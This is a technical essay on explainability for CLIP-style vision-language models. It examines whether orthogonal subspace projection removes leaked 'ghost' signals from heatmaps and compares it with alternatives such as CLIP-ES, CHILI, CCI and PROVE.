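Bilgiç and colleagues prove one property of the query that OSP produces. If r is the residual and d₁ to d_T are the text embeddings of the atoms that OMP picked, then

⟨r, dⱼ⟩ = 0 for every j from 1 to T

The residual of an orthogonal projection is always orthogonal to the atoms projected out, so the proof is sound for any set of atoms that leaves a nonzero residual. The paper then draws a stronger conclusion, that if a distractor explains a region of the image, its contribution to the map vanishes, so OSP removes ghost signals "by construction". That conclusion is about an image, but the proof compares texts only with other texts.

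### Why the dog can stay bright

A query perpendicular to the text embedding of "dog" can still match an image patch that shows a dog. The heatmap compares the query with the patch's embedding, which differs from the text embedding, and two perpendicular vectors can both overlap with a third. For example, north and east are perpendicular, but an arrow pointing north-east overlaps with both.

This is why the "cat" map in the three-patch example still marks the dog after OSP removes the ghost signal. The new query, (0, 1, 0), has a dot product of zero with "dog", but its map has values of 0.30 for the dog patch and 0.10 each for the grass and the sky. The projection lowers the raw response to the dog from 0.72 to 0.30, but the dog patch goes from 2.8 to 3 times as bright as the grass.

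To find out when the stronger conclusion would hold, split a patch embedding p into its projection onto the selected atoms and a rest p⊥. The residual is perpendicular to the atoms, so the first part contributes nothing:

⟨r, p⟩ = ⟨r, p⊥⟩

OSP thus removes the response to everything in the patch that the atoms' text embeddings can reproduce. The patch's value is zero only if p⊥ is also perpendicular to r, a condition Jiang and colleagues call partial orthogonality of the query and the patch given the atoms. One case is a patch that is a linear combination of the atoms, which makes p⊥ zero. The dog patch in the example is not such a combination, because projecting it off "dog" leaves (0, 0.3, 0.52).

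For the displayed map, a weaker condition is enough. If ⟨r, p⊥⟩ is the same for every patch, rescaling cancels it and the map highlights no patch. *One Geometry, Different Outcomes* (2026) uses similar reasoning about the modality gap. It splits CLIP-style scores into a part along one dominant direction and a part perpendicular to it, and argues that the importance of each part depends on what a task holds fixed and what it varies. A heatmap holds the query fixed and varies the patch, so an offset shared by all patches cannot create a peak.

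The same conditions apply to AttentionCAM without its ReLU, because each value in a strictly linear map is the dot product of the query with a vector computed from the image. That vector takes the place of p.

Because of the modality gap, the embeddings of real patches are unlikely to be combinations of a few text embeddings. In *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026), a linear classifier distinguished CLIP's image embeddings from its text embeddings with 100 per cent accuracy. Two papers on teaching CLIP new classes over time, *Mind the Gap* (2025) and *GR4CIL* (2026), argue that the text embeddings of the classes do not span all the directions that distinguish images. *GR4CIL* adds a second classifier that uses only directions perpendicular to the text embeddings.

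These findings rule out the easy way of meeting the condition, but they don't show that OSP usually fails. The residual is a combination of text embeddings, so any part of a patch that is perpendicular to all texts has no effect on the map. The dog stays bright only if its patches contain more of the direction r than other patches do. Typical CLIP scores leave plenty of room for that. Kazmierczak and colleagues found an average score of about 0.19 between ImageNet photographs and the names of visible parts, and a vector with a cosine of 0.19 to an atom has less than 4 per cent of its squared length along that atom.

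### What concept erasure adds

Concept erasure researchers have studied the stricter goal of changing a model's internal vectors so that nobody can predict a concept, such as a person's gender, from them. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022) defines the linear version as finding a projection after which no linear classifier can predict the concept's label.

Such methods use labelled examples of the vectors to learn what to remove. OSP uses a word to define the direction it removes. It changes only the query, so the patch embeddings still contain all their original information about the dog.

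For a heatmap, the erasure standard would require at least that dog patches and other patches have the same average value in the "cat" map. The direction to remove is then the difference between the average dog patch and the average other patch. In the three-patch example this is (0.6, 0.2, −0.45), which differs from the text embedding (1, 0, 0). Removing this direction from the "cat" embedding gives raw values of 0.456 for the dog, 0.456 for the grass and 0.455 for the sky. The dog no longer stands out, although rescaling would still stretch these differences to the full range and put the grass at 1. Unlike OSP, this method requires someone to supply examples of dog patches.

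A linear guarantee does not rule out that a non-linear classifier could still recover the erased concept. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) introduces a projection method meant to block both linear and non-linear classifiers, and reports that recovering the concept became steadily harder as the projection kept fewer dimensions. A projection that keeps most dimensions may therefore leave much of the concept recoverable. With CLIP on ImageNet-Segmentation, OSP removes at most 32 of 512 dimensions.

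*Hidden not Deleted* (2026), which studies how networks suppress overlapping features, notes that training can reduce a feature's magnitude without removing the network's ability to discriminate by it. Similarly, the "cat" map's value at the dog patch falls by more than half, but the map still picks out the dog.

### Objects that OMP did not select

The guarantee covers only the selected atoms. In the example with "sheep", "goat" and "dog", stopping after one atom removes "goat" but leaves the normalised query with a cosine of 0.23 to "dog", down from 0.60. The query is not orthogonal to "dog", even though the dictionary contains it, because "dog" was not selected.

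Often the dictionary will not contain the relevant object at all. For the negative prompts on ImageNet-Segmentation, Bilgiç and colleagues drew the absent class at random, so a photograph of a dog might get the query "violin". A language model that lists look-alikes, scene companions and broader or narrower terms for "violin" has little reason to name a dog. The dictionary of class names does include dogs, but for CLIP, OMP picks only 3 to 17 of its 444 names, and it picks them by their similarity to "violin" without looking at the photograph. If the object in the picture is not among the selected atoms, the lemma applies to the new query just as it did to the old one:

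new map = ⟨r, a⟩ × map for "dog" + map for the part of r perpendicular to "dog"

where a is the embedding of "dog" and r now has length 1.

The coefficient ⟨r, a⟩ may still be much smaller than before, because projecting out the selected atoms also removes most of the common direction. In the idealised case where every pair of embeddings has a cosine of 0.59, the query's cosine with an unlisted concept falls to 0.30 after one atom, 0.10 after five and 0.02 after 27. OSP can therefore weaken leakage from unlisted objects, as subtracting an average does.

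Differences in wording matter less. Suppose a query has a cosine of 0.6 with both "a person" and "a human", and the embeddings of those two phrases have a cosine of 0.94 with each other. Projecting out "a person" then reduces the query's cosine with "a human" to about 0.05.

The similarity cut-off leaves a larger gap in the guarantee. It discards the atoms with the largest coefficients in the lemma, which are the ones the theory predicts will produce the strongest ghost signals.

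### What the query loses

Lowering the cut-off protects the target's meaning. *LiteEmbed* (2026) computed the principal components of CLIP's text embeddings for animals, vehicles and food. The first component separated broad categories, placing a British Shorthair cat and an SUV much further apart than two breeds of cat. The fourth mostly captured finer distinctions. Projecting "animal" out of "cat" therefore probably removes much of what distinguishes a cat from a car, so the query has to rely on features that separate one animal from another.

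Removing look-alikes also weakens the response to the target. If a patch matches the target's text embedding perfectly, OSP lowers its value from 1 to the length of the residual, which is 0.31 after removing one atom whose cosine with the target is 0.95. The new query still has length 1, so random noise in the patches produces responses as large as before. The target's signal-to-noise ratio therefore falls by the same factor as its value, and rescaling then amplifies signal and noise equally.

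A different linear edit would not avoid this drawback. *Hidden not Deleted* proves that a linear map which leaves one direction unchanged and sends another to zero must stretch some vectors by a factor of at least 1/√(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the cosine between the two directions. The factor is 1.24 for a cosine of 0.59 and 3.2 for 0.95. No such map exists if the directions coincide. For a single atom, OSP's final division by length magnifies the residual by exactly this factor. The division also makes the raw values less useful for judging whether an object is absent. In the three-patch example, it raises the response to the dog from 0.24 to 0.30.

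*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) gives a formula that sets an embedding's score for one concept to zero and preserves its scores for all the other concepts on a list. Ordinary projection gives the same result only if the concept vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. For example, suppose the list contains the earlier vectors "sheep" = (0.6, 0.48, 0.64) and "goat" = (0.6, 0.8, 0), along with "animal" = (1, 0, 0). All three have length 1, but no two are perpendicular, so the formula and ordinary projection give different results.

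| Query | Vector | Dot product with "goat" | Dot product with "animal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original "sheep" | (0.60, 0.48, 0.64) | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| Projected off "goat" | (0.15, −0.12, 0.64) | 0 | 0.15 |
| "goat" removed, "animal" preserved | (0.60, −0.45, 0.64) | 0 | 0.60 |

The formula keeps all of the overlap with "animal", but the second coordinate changes from 0.48 to −0.45. Any feature that sets goats apart from animals in general now greatly lowers a patch's score, even if sheep have it too.

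*LEACE* (2023), a paper on linear concept erasure, also shows that orthogonal projection can remove more than necessary. In its example, each data point has two features. The first is −1 or 1 at random, and the second is the sum of the first and the label, which is also −1 or 1. An orthogonal projection hides the label by setting the second feature to zero. An oblique projection hides it equally well by replacing the second feature with a copy of the first. The average squared change is 2 for the orthogonal projection and 1 for the oblique one. *LEACE* requires data to find the oblique projection, while OSP works from only a list of words.

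### The Taylor defence

Everything so far assumed a linear map. For methods with a ReLU or a softmax, Bilgiç and colleagues rely on a first-order Taylor expansion. For a text embedding t near a base embedding a₀, a smooth map g satisfies

g(t) ≈ g(a₀) + J(t − a₀)

where J contains the first derivatives. The error is at most ½‖H‖ × |t − a₀|², where H contains the second derivatives. They argue that the change |t − a₀| "remains small" because OSP rotates the query on the unit sphere and does not shift it far.

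However, a rotation can move a vector a long way. If the residual has length |r| before normalisation, the distance between the old and new queries is √(2 − 2|r|). In the equal-cosine case, this distance is 0.62 (a turn of 36 degrees) for one atom and 0.84 (49 degrees) for 32 atoms, the largest number in the CLIP settings for ImageNet-Segmentation. Two class names with the average cosine of 0.59 are 0.91 apart, so OSP with many atoms moves "cat" almost as far as replacing it with another class name would. For distances of 0.62 to 0.84, the error bound is 0.19 to 0.35 times ‖H‖. Bilgiç and colleagues do not estimate ‖H‖, so it is hard to tell from the bound how large the real error is.

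The bound also assumes that the map is smooth, but a ReLU has a kink at zero. In the earlier attention entry, the direction shared with "dog" outweighs a response of 0.2 from the rest of "cat", so the ReLU returns 0. The Taylor expansion around the "cat" query predicts that small changes will leave the entry at 0. But when OSP removes the shared direction, the entry becomes 0.25 after normalisation, so the new map contains a response that the original did not.

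Even an accurate expansion would not prove the lemma. Expanding around "cat" gives the response to "dog" through the entries active for the "cat" query, but the real "dog" map uses the entries active for the "dog" query, which may be different. If they are, the leaked term is related to the "dog" map but is not a scaled copy of it.

Bilgiç and colleagues also note that OSP improved AUROC for the non-linear methods, which they take as confirmation of the approximation. But this improvement doesn't test linearity, because it would also occur if OSP helped mainly by removing the common direction.

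*OrthoEraser* (2026), which uses orthogonal projection to remove concepts from image generators, makes a more modest claim. It states that its constraint holds strictly within one linear subspace at one layer. Because the later layers are highly non-linear, it describes the projection as a first-order approximation and perfect separation in the final pixels as analytically intractable.

### The diffusion variant

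For Stable Diffusion, even orthogonality is missing in practice. Bilgiç and colleagues report eight settings of the weight β for DAAM, one for each combination of two datasets and four dictionaries. Five are 0.1, and the largest is 0.5. With these weights, the new key would be orthogonal to a selected distractor only by coincidence, whichever of the two possible formulas the code uses.

A full projection would not guarantee a dark region either. The attention score at an image position is the dot product of that position's vector with the key of the word, so the problem with patches returns. Let the keys of "dog" and "cat" be (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and let a position that shows the dog have the vector (2, 1), with the factor √d already included. If the only other word in the prompt scores 0, the position gives "cat" the following weights:

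| Change to the "cat" key | Score before softmax | Weight after softmax |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 | 0.88 |
| β = 0.1 | 1.88 | 0.87 |
| β = 0.5 | 1.40 | 0.80 |
| Full projection | 0.80 | 0.69 |

The most common setting changes the weight by about 0.01. Even a score of exactly 0 would give "cat" a weight of 0.5 here, because the softmax divides all the attention among the words.

### Whether a leaked map is an error

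A leaked map can still be faithful to CLIP's score. *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (2026) explains CLIP's classifications with lists of concepts, and tests their faithfulness by removing the most important concepts and measuring how far the score falls. The equivalent test for a heatmap is to cover the dog and see whether the "cat" score drops. If it does, a "cat" map that marks the dog is faithful.

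CLIP's scores do depend on related objects in this way. In Kazmierczak and colleagues' ImageNet experiment, images with a visible part, such as a paw, scored 4.53 points higher for that part than images of a different kind of object. The kind of object alone accounted for 4.36 of these points. A faithful map for "paw" should therefore mark much more than the paw.

OSP maps the score ⟨r, v⟩ instead of ⟨t, v⟩. In the three-patch example, the OSP map leaves out the ghost signal, which makes up nearly two thirds of the original "cat" map's total. Bilgiç and colleagues warn that a model with a hallucinated explanation may be "right for the wrong reasons". If it is, a map without the shared directions will not show those reasons.

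Evidence that looks wrong can be the most useful part of an explanation. In *From What to How*, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) calculated how much each of thousands of learned features inside CLIP contributes to a score. They checked the results by switching features off and on and recording CLIP's output. They then looked for features that contributed far more than usual to a high score for the wrong class, and found over 220 failures of this kind. The causes were ambiguous words like "crane", compound nouns like "Egyptian cat", writing in the image and misleading visual cues.

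Dreyer and colleagues trained a skin cancer classifier on the embeddings of a CLIP model for dermatology. Their attributions showed that the classifier used a red tint in the photograph as evidence against melanoma. Adding red to the images reduced its accuracy on melanomas from 80.5 to 59.9 per cent. After they retrained it with random variation along the "red" direction, adding red reduced accuracy by 5.1 points. Projecting the red tint out of the explanation, because it is not part of what "melanoma" means, would have hidden the classifier's reliance on it.

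The best reply on behalf of OSP is that users often want to know something else. Someone who looks at a "cat" map usually asks what supports "cat" in particular, and evidence that would support "dog" just as well is no answer. Philosophers and researchers in explainable AI call this a contrastive explanation: it says why the outcome was one thing and not another. When the target is in the picture, OSP can serve this purpose well. Add a fourth patch to the example, with the embedding (0.5, 0.7, 0.51), that shows a real cat. After min-max rescaling, the maps are:

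| Patch | "cat" | "cat" with OSP | "cat" minus "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Dog | 0.81 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Grass | 0.17 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Sky | 0 | 0 | 0.27 |

The original map hardly distinguishes the two animals, and the OSP map makes the difference obvious.

The last column uses the plain difference of the two text embeddings as the query. It also answers a contrastive question, and its advantage over OSP is that it explains a quantity CLIP's classifications depend on. CLIP ranks "cat" above "dog" when S_cat − S_dog is positive. OSP with "dog" as its only atom explains S_cat − 0.6 × S_dog, up to a constant factor, and none of CLIP's decisions depends on that number. The argument from contrastive explanation therefore supports subtracting the whole "dog" embedding at least as much as it supports projection. With many atoms, the contrast is harder to state, since the user would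 have to know which distractors OMP picked and with what coefficients.

Bilgiç and colleagues partly address the objection by testing their maps with insertion and deletion scores that use the original query. These scores check whether the pixels the OSP map ranks highly still matter to CLIP's score for that query.

When an object is absent, a good contrastive map may have to show evidence against it. Without the cat patch, the difference query gives −0.08 for the dog, −0.04 for the grass and 0.04 for the sky, so the dog counts as evidence against "cat", as it should. Rescaling hides this by making the sky the brightest patch, and a ReLU would remove both negative values. *What is Missing?* (2026) found a related problem with attribution in a small network trained to detect whether an image contains a green pixel. One of the network's outputs responded to the absence of green, but standard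 attribution for that output showed this poorly. Computing attributions for the non-target classes did reveal the missing pixel.

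## Remedies that leave the text vector alone

A gradient-based map explains whichever score is differentiated, so we can examine why CLIP prefers "cat" to "dog" by differentiating a score that compares the two, without editing either text embedding. Other researchers have changed how they extract information from CLIP's image encoder, or trained a small network to detect when an object is absent.

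### Taking the gradient of a probability

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *CLIP is Also an Efficient Segmenter*, use Grad-CAM to outline objects in photographs that come only with labels such as "boat". Their method, CLIP-ES, tackles a fault close to leakage: the map for "boat" spreads onto the water, and the map for "train" spreads onto the railway. Their main change is to replace the score S with a probability. For a list of labels with text embeddings tⱼ, let Yⱼ = ⟨tⱼ, v⟩ / τ, where τ is a constant called the temperature. The probability of label c is then

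s_c = exp(Y_c) / Σⱼ exp(Yⱼ)

By the chain rule, the gradient of s_c with respect to anything inside the image encoder is

∇s_c = s_c (∇Y_c − Σⱼ sⱼ ∇Yⱼ)

Lin and colleagues derive an equivalent formula and conclude that the other labels suppress the target's feature weights. One more step shows what this does to the query. Each ∇Yⱼ is linear in tⱼ, so

∇s_c = (s_c / τ) ∇⟨t_c − Σⱼ sⱼ tⱼ, v⟩

Although CLIP-ES leaves the text embeddings unchanged, its softmax map is therefore an ordinary Grad-CAM map for a different query, the target's embedding minus a probability-weighted average of all the embeddings on the list. The factor s_c / τ is positive, so min-max rescaling cancels it.

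The average includes the target itself. Taking the target out gives

t_c − Σⱼ sⱼ tⱼ = (1 − s_c)(t_c − o)

where o is an average of the other labels' embeddings, with weights that add up to 1. The map thus explains the gap between the target's score and a weighted average of its rivals' scores. Feature surgery in CLIP Surgery subtracts the same kind of average, but its mild temperature makes the weights almost equal. OpenAI's released CLIP models multiply cosines by about 100. If CLIP-ES keeps that factor, a label that scores 0.1 higher than another gets about 22,000 times its weight.

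Suppose a photograph shows a dog on grass, and the cosines are 0.27 for "dog", 0.23 for "grass", 0.22 for "sheep" and 0.15 for "violin". With a factor of 100, each query loses the following multiples of the other embeddings:

| Query | "dog" | "grass" | "sheep" | "violin" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" | – | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.00 |
| "sheep" | 0.98 | 0.02 | – | 0.00 |
| "violin" | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.01 | – |

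OSP selects distractors by their similarity to the query, so it may never remove "dog" from "violin". The softmax selects them by what CLIP detects in the photograph, and here it subtracts "dog" from both absent labels. As long as "dog" is on the list, this avoids one of the main gaps in OSP's guarantee.

The two methods also subtract different amounts. If the cosine between "sheep" and "dog" is 0.6, projection subtracts 0.6 times the "dog" vector. The softmax subtracts nearly the whole vector, which leaves a dot product of about −0.4 with "dog", so evidence for a dog counts against a sheep. Because its weights add up to 1, the softmax also removes nearly all of the common direction, while projecting out a single distractor leaves a good part of it.

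Lin and colleagues tested CLIP-ES on Pascal VOC 2012, which has 20 object classes. Plain Grad-CAM had an mIoU of 49.4 per cent. A softmax over the 20 class names raised it to 53.3, and a list of background words raised it to 58.6. "Boat" gained 22.8 points and "train" 13.7. The choice of token used to compute the score mattered even more. Lin and colleagues used the average of the patch tokens, and using the class token instead gave only 43.8.

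The method's main drawback is that it needs labels. As *Foundation Model Assisted Weakly Supervised Semantic Segmentation* (2023) restates it, the softmax runs over the classes known to be in the photograph and a hand-written list of background words such as "ground", "grass" and "railroad". That suits segmentation with labelled photographs, but a user who doesn't know what a photograph shows can't supply the classes. The experiments also don't include queries for absent objects.

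Synonyms on the list would be as risky as in OSP's dictionary. Lin and colleagues add them to the target's prompt instead. Replacing "person" with "person with clothes, people, human" raised the score for that class from 43.6 to 51.6 per cent.

Labels that are all correct can also compete. Lin and colleagues compared 20 prompt templates and found that templates that made one of the classes present in the image dominate tended to give worse maps. They chose "a clean origami" followed by the class name, because it spread the probability most evenly.

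CLIP-ES needs no training, and it took about 0.4 hours to draw and refine the maps for 10,582 photographs, or 0.14 seconds each. Other papers have adopted parts of it. *CLIP as RNN* (2023) uses background queries to suppress false positives, and *Frozen CLIP* (2024) uses the softmax step to make the initial maps for a trained segmentation model.

For an absent object, the softmax gives the right kind of evidence, but the displayed map can still mislead. The ReLU may remove the dog from the "sheep" map, but rescaling then stretches any faint response that remains to full brightness. The probability is more informative than the map. In the example, "sheep" gets only 0.7 per cent, a clear sign that its map should not be trusted. However, the probability depends on the other labels in the list. If "violin" were the only other label, "sheep" would get 99.9 per cent.

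### Separating the object from its context

A map can also mark the wrong region because CLIP treats the surroundings as evidence. Kazmierczak and colleagues found that the score for a bird part was almost the same whether or not the part was visible, and they found a similar result with monuments. The names of elements such as arches and columns scored 18.16 on average when the element was visible, 18.09 when it was missing from a monument of the same style, and 16.71 for monuments of another style. Framing may partly explain why the first two scores are so close, since the images without the element included many more close-ups, which tend to score higher.

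Their remedy, CHILI (Concept Hallucination Inhibition via Localized Interpretability), shares an author with OSP, Gianni Franchi, but works on the image embedding. Apart from a small rest, it splits v into one vector for each combination of layer, attention head and token. The dot products of these vectors with the query give one map for each head. CHILI then takes three steps:

1. It smooths each map with a median filter, which replaces every value with the median of its 3 by 3 neighbourhood. This removes isolated spikes, which Vision Transformers tend to produce at patches where they store information about the whole image.
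2. It compares each head's maps with known outlines of the concept and gives the head a weight w, the average of 1 − exp(−α × IoU). Here α is a constant, and IoU is the overlap between the outline and the above-average part of the map.
3. It multiplies each head's map by w and adds up the results to get the object map. The same maps multiplied by 1 − w form the context map.

CHILI uses one weight per head, so an encoder with 12 layers of 12 heads needs 144 weights, which stay the same for every image and query. It gives more weight to heads whose maps usually follow outlines and less to the rest. Because the weights are fixed, it does not separate object from context patch by patch.

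CHILI does not address the overlap between text embeddings. Apart from the median filter, its object map is linear in the query, so the leakage lemma still applies. For the query "sheep", CHILI may remove attribution on grass that is only associated with sheep, but it cannot remove attribution on a dog that resembles one. CHILI changes the image side and OSP changes the text side, so the two can be combined.

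Bilgiç and colleagues set their work apart by saying that CHILI "does not address the hallucination of attribution maps". Kazmierczak and colleagues did test its maps, but only for things that were in the picture. These are their mIoU scores on ImageNet, in per cent:

| Map | Whole objects | Object parts |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 44.50 | not reported |
| CheferCAM | 47.47 | not reported |
| All heads added up | 57.14 | 46.17 |
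| CHILI | 60.22 | 47.74 |

Summing the maps of all heads already beats Grad-CAM by 12.6 points. CHILI's weights add another 3.1 points, but only 1.6 for object parts.

The gains in detecting absence are also modest. Kazmierczak and colleagues checked whether CHILI's object score, the sum of the object map, could distinguish images with a part from images of the same class without it. AUROC, which is 0.5 for guessing, rose from 0.550 with the sum over all heads to 0.587 with the object score for monuments, from 0.495 to 0.596 for ImageNet, and from 0.485 to 0.533 for birds. Even on ImageNet, an image with the part outranks one without it only about 60 per cent of the time, so weighting the heads removes only a little of CLIP's reliance on context.

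CHILI needs no further training of CLIP, but someone has to supply outlines of the concepts. Kazmierczak and colleagues acknowledge two other limitations: the method assumes that each head has one role, and it ignores how earlier layers affect later ones.

Concept bottleneck models are classifiers that first score a list of concepts and then predict the class from those scores. Replacing CLIP's full score with CHILI's object score in these models lowered accuracy by 0.15 to 0.75 percentage points on the three datasets. CHILI has an advantage over OSP here, because the classifier uses the same number that the map explains.

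### Hiding regions and measuring the score

A more direct test than a gradient is to hide a region and see how far the score falls. Agarwal and colleagues do this with Cluster-based Concept Importance (CCI). CCI groups an image's patches by the similarity of their embeddings, using a standard clustering algorithm called K-means. The published examples have seven groups, which might correspond to a dog's coat, its face, the grass and so on. For each group, CCI blocks attention to its patches in every layer and head and computes the score again. If v_k is the image embedding with group k hidden, the drop in score is

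Δₖ = ⟨t, v⟩ − ⟨t, v_k⟩ = ⟨t, v − v_k⟩

All patches in a group get the same value, the group's share of the total drop. CCI requires no gradients or training, and with seven groups it runs the image encoder eight times.

Neither v nor v_k depends on the text, so the drop is linear in the query and the leakage lemma holds for it exactly. CCI therefore also contains the ghost signal, but as part of a measured drop in the score.

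Agarwal and colleagues also used CCI to study CLIP's mistakes, drawing the map for the label that CLIP had wrongly chosen, which usually names something absent from the image. On ImageNet, the map mainly marked the background in 9.1 per cent of the errors. In 46.6 per cent it marked the foreground, and the chosen label looked similar to the correct one, as when CLIP mistook a chimpanzee for a siamang, a kind of gibbon. They used the language model GPT-4o to judge this similarity from the names. A "siamang" map that marks the chimpanzee correctly shows where the winning score came from, even though it looks like leakage. The wrong labels studied here all scored higher than every other label, so these results do not show what happens with a weaker absent query such as "violin".

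CCI also did best in tests that remove or reveal the highest-ranked pixels and track CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet:

| Map | Removing pixels (lower is better) | Revealing pixels (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.342 | 0.268 |
| CLIP Surgery | 0.312 | 0.383 |
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.246 | 0.384 |
| CCI | 0.181 | 0.418 |

Grad-ECLIP, a gradient method made for CLIP, weights features by their gradients and patches by a softened form of attention. CCI's lead in the removal test is partly to be expected, because CCI also ranks regions by the effect of hiding them. However, the test hides regions by replacing pixels with noise, while CCI does so by blocking attention.

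For an absent query, the raw drops are safer to read than the finished map. CCI divides each drop by the sum of all drops, which works if the sum is positive. Suppose that hiding the dog raises the "sheep" score by 0.02, and hiding two other groups lowers it by 0.01 and 0.005. The drops sum to −0.005, so the dog gets a weight of 4 and the other groups get −2 and −1, which makes the dog the brightest region in the map even though it counted against "sheep".

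### A separate answer for absence

None of these methods can indicate that nothing in the image matches the query. PROVE (Nautiyal et al.) adds this ability by training a small adapter network on top of a frozen CLIP. The adapter uses the patch features, the text embedding and the Grad-ECLIP map to estimate what fraction of each patch belongs to the queried object.

Its output for each patch is a Beta distribution, a distribution over the numbers between 0 and 1 with two parameters. In PROVE, α equals 1 plus the evidence that the patch belongs to the object, and β equals 1 plus the evidence that it doesn't. The patch's brightness in the map is the mean of the distribution, and a second number, the vacuity, measures the lack of evidence:

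mean = α / (α + β)

vacuity = 2 / (α + β)

| α | β | Mean | Vacuity | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.1 | part of the object |
| 1 | 19 | 0.05 | 0.1 | background |
| 10 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.1 | about half covered |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 | no evidence either way |

An ordinary heatmap would show the last two cases in the same colour.

Nautiyal and colleagues trained the adapter on about 209,000 pairs of an image and a description, with outlines of the objects. In 9.1 per cent of the pairs, the image contains nothing that fits the description. One could train the adapter to call every patch in these images background, but such patches would then look the same as the background around an object that is present. Nautiyal and colleagues instead penalise any departure from α = β = 1, the state of no evidence. The absence score is

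A = −max(α + β)

where the maximum runs over all patches. If every patch stays near the starting state, the largest sum is about 2 and A is about −2. If one patch reaches a sum of 18, A is −18 or lower, and the method reports the object as present.

A patch also gets a large sum when the adapter is sure that it is background, so the score treats an image full of confident background as evidence that the object is present. Nautiyal and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that a small object may leave weak evidence while the patches around it are clearly background. The score works only because training reserves the no-evidence state for absent objects. Using the largest α alone, which has a more natural meaning, was nearly as accurate.

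They tested detection on two parts of gRefCOCO, the dataset that also supplied the training pairs. One part has mostly people and the other mostly objects. They chose the threshold on separate data to keep at least 90 per cent of the queries whose object was present.

| Method | AUROC, people | AUROC, objects | Absent queries rejected | Present queries kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.682 | 0.746 | 57% and 52% | 71% and 85% |
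| Same adapter without Beta | 0.823 | 0.789 | 64% and 67% | 86% and 75% |
| PROVE | 0.849 | 0.813 | 66% and 67% | 93% and 87% |

PROVE misses about a third of the absent queries. Most of its advantage over Grad-ECLIP comes from training, since the version that outputs one number per patch achieves most of the same improvement. The labelled absent examples are essential, because AUROC fell to 0.56 for people and 0.57 for objects when Nautiyal and colleagues dropped the penalty that uses them. They describe PROVE as needing no supervised presence classifier, and its design has none, but it does learn from labels that mark absence. The detection test leaves out CLIP Surgery and CLIP's plain score S. S would have been a useful baseline because it needs no training.

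When the queried object was in the image, Nautiyal and colleagues compared the map's brightest patches with the object's outline. "Overlap" is the intersection over union between the object and the brightest patches, using as many patches as the object covers. "Hits" is how often the single brightest patch lies on the object. Both are percentages.

| Test set | Grad-ECLIP: overlap, hits | CLIP Surgery: overlap, hits | PROVE: overlap, hits |
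|---|---|---|---|
| gRefCOCO, people | 28.3, 55.2 | 29.9, 49.5 | 61.6, 85.5 |
| gRefCOCO, objects | 30.2, 52.2 | 31.0, 43.3 | 53.8, 75.9 |
| Flickr30k Entities | 44.0, 82.0 | 45.7, 82.2 | 52.7, 76.4 |
| PhraseCut | 35.0, 58.6 | 40.3, 63.0 | 35.4, 51.2 |

PROVE's large lead on gRefCOCO does not extend to the two datasets it was not trained on. On PhraseCut, CLIP Surgery beats it on both measures without training. A version of the adapter trained only to localise, without the Beta distribution, did as well or slightly better on both measures, so the distribution does not explain the maps' accuracy. The distribution is useful because it measures uncertainty. When Nautiyal and colleagues discarded the half of PROVE's predictions for people that had the highest vacuity, average overlap rose from about 62 to 75 per cent.

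### Does the fault lie in the query or the features?

Nautiyal and colleagues argue that CLIP's training never teaches it to represent an object that is missing from a scene it otherwise matches. They attribute the problem to what the frozen features represent, not to how a method reads them. If they are right, changing the query cannot fix it. Bilgiç and colleagues instead attribute the problem to the text embeddings.

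PROVE's results are evidence against the strong form of Nautiyal and colleagues' claim. The adapter leaves CLIP frozen, and its only information about the image is CLIP's features and a map computed from them. If the adapter can distinguish absent objects from present ones, and does not do so from the query's wording alone, the features must already contain some of the information needed, but CLIP lacks a simple way to read it out.

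Even this weaker claim implies a limit on OSP. For a dot-product map, OSP replaces one weighted sum of a patch's features with another. This gives one number per patch, and a low value can mean either evidence against the object or no evidence. The adapter can also compare patches with each other, and it takes as input the 768 numbers that ViT-B/16 computes for each patch before projecting them into the 512-dimensional common space. OSP's new query can use only the information that remains after that projection.

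Bilgiç and colleagues' results with the Gemini dictionary fit this limit. Averaged over nine combinations of model and attribution method, OSP raised the mIoU for present objects from 48.20 to 51.61 per cent. The mIoU for absent objects, where lower is better, rose slightly from 40.12 to 40.27 per cent. AUROC rose from 70.65 to 75.52 per cent, but sharper maps of present objects can also raise AUROC. On average, changing the query improved the maps of objects in the picture but did little to stop the maps of absent objects from marking the objects that were there.
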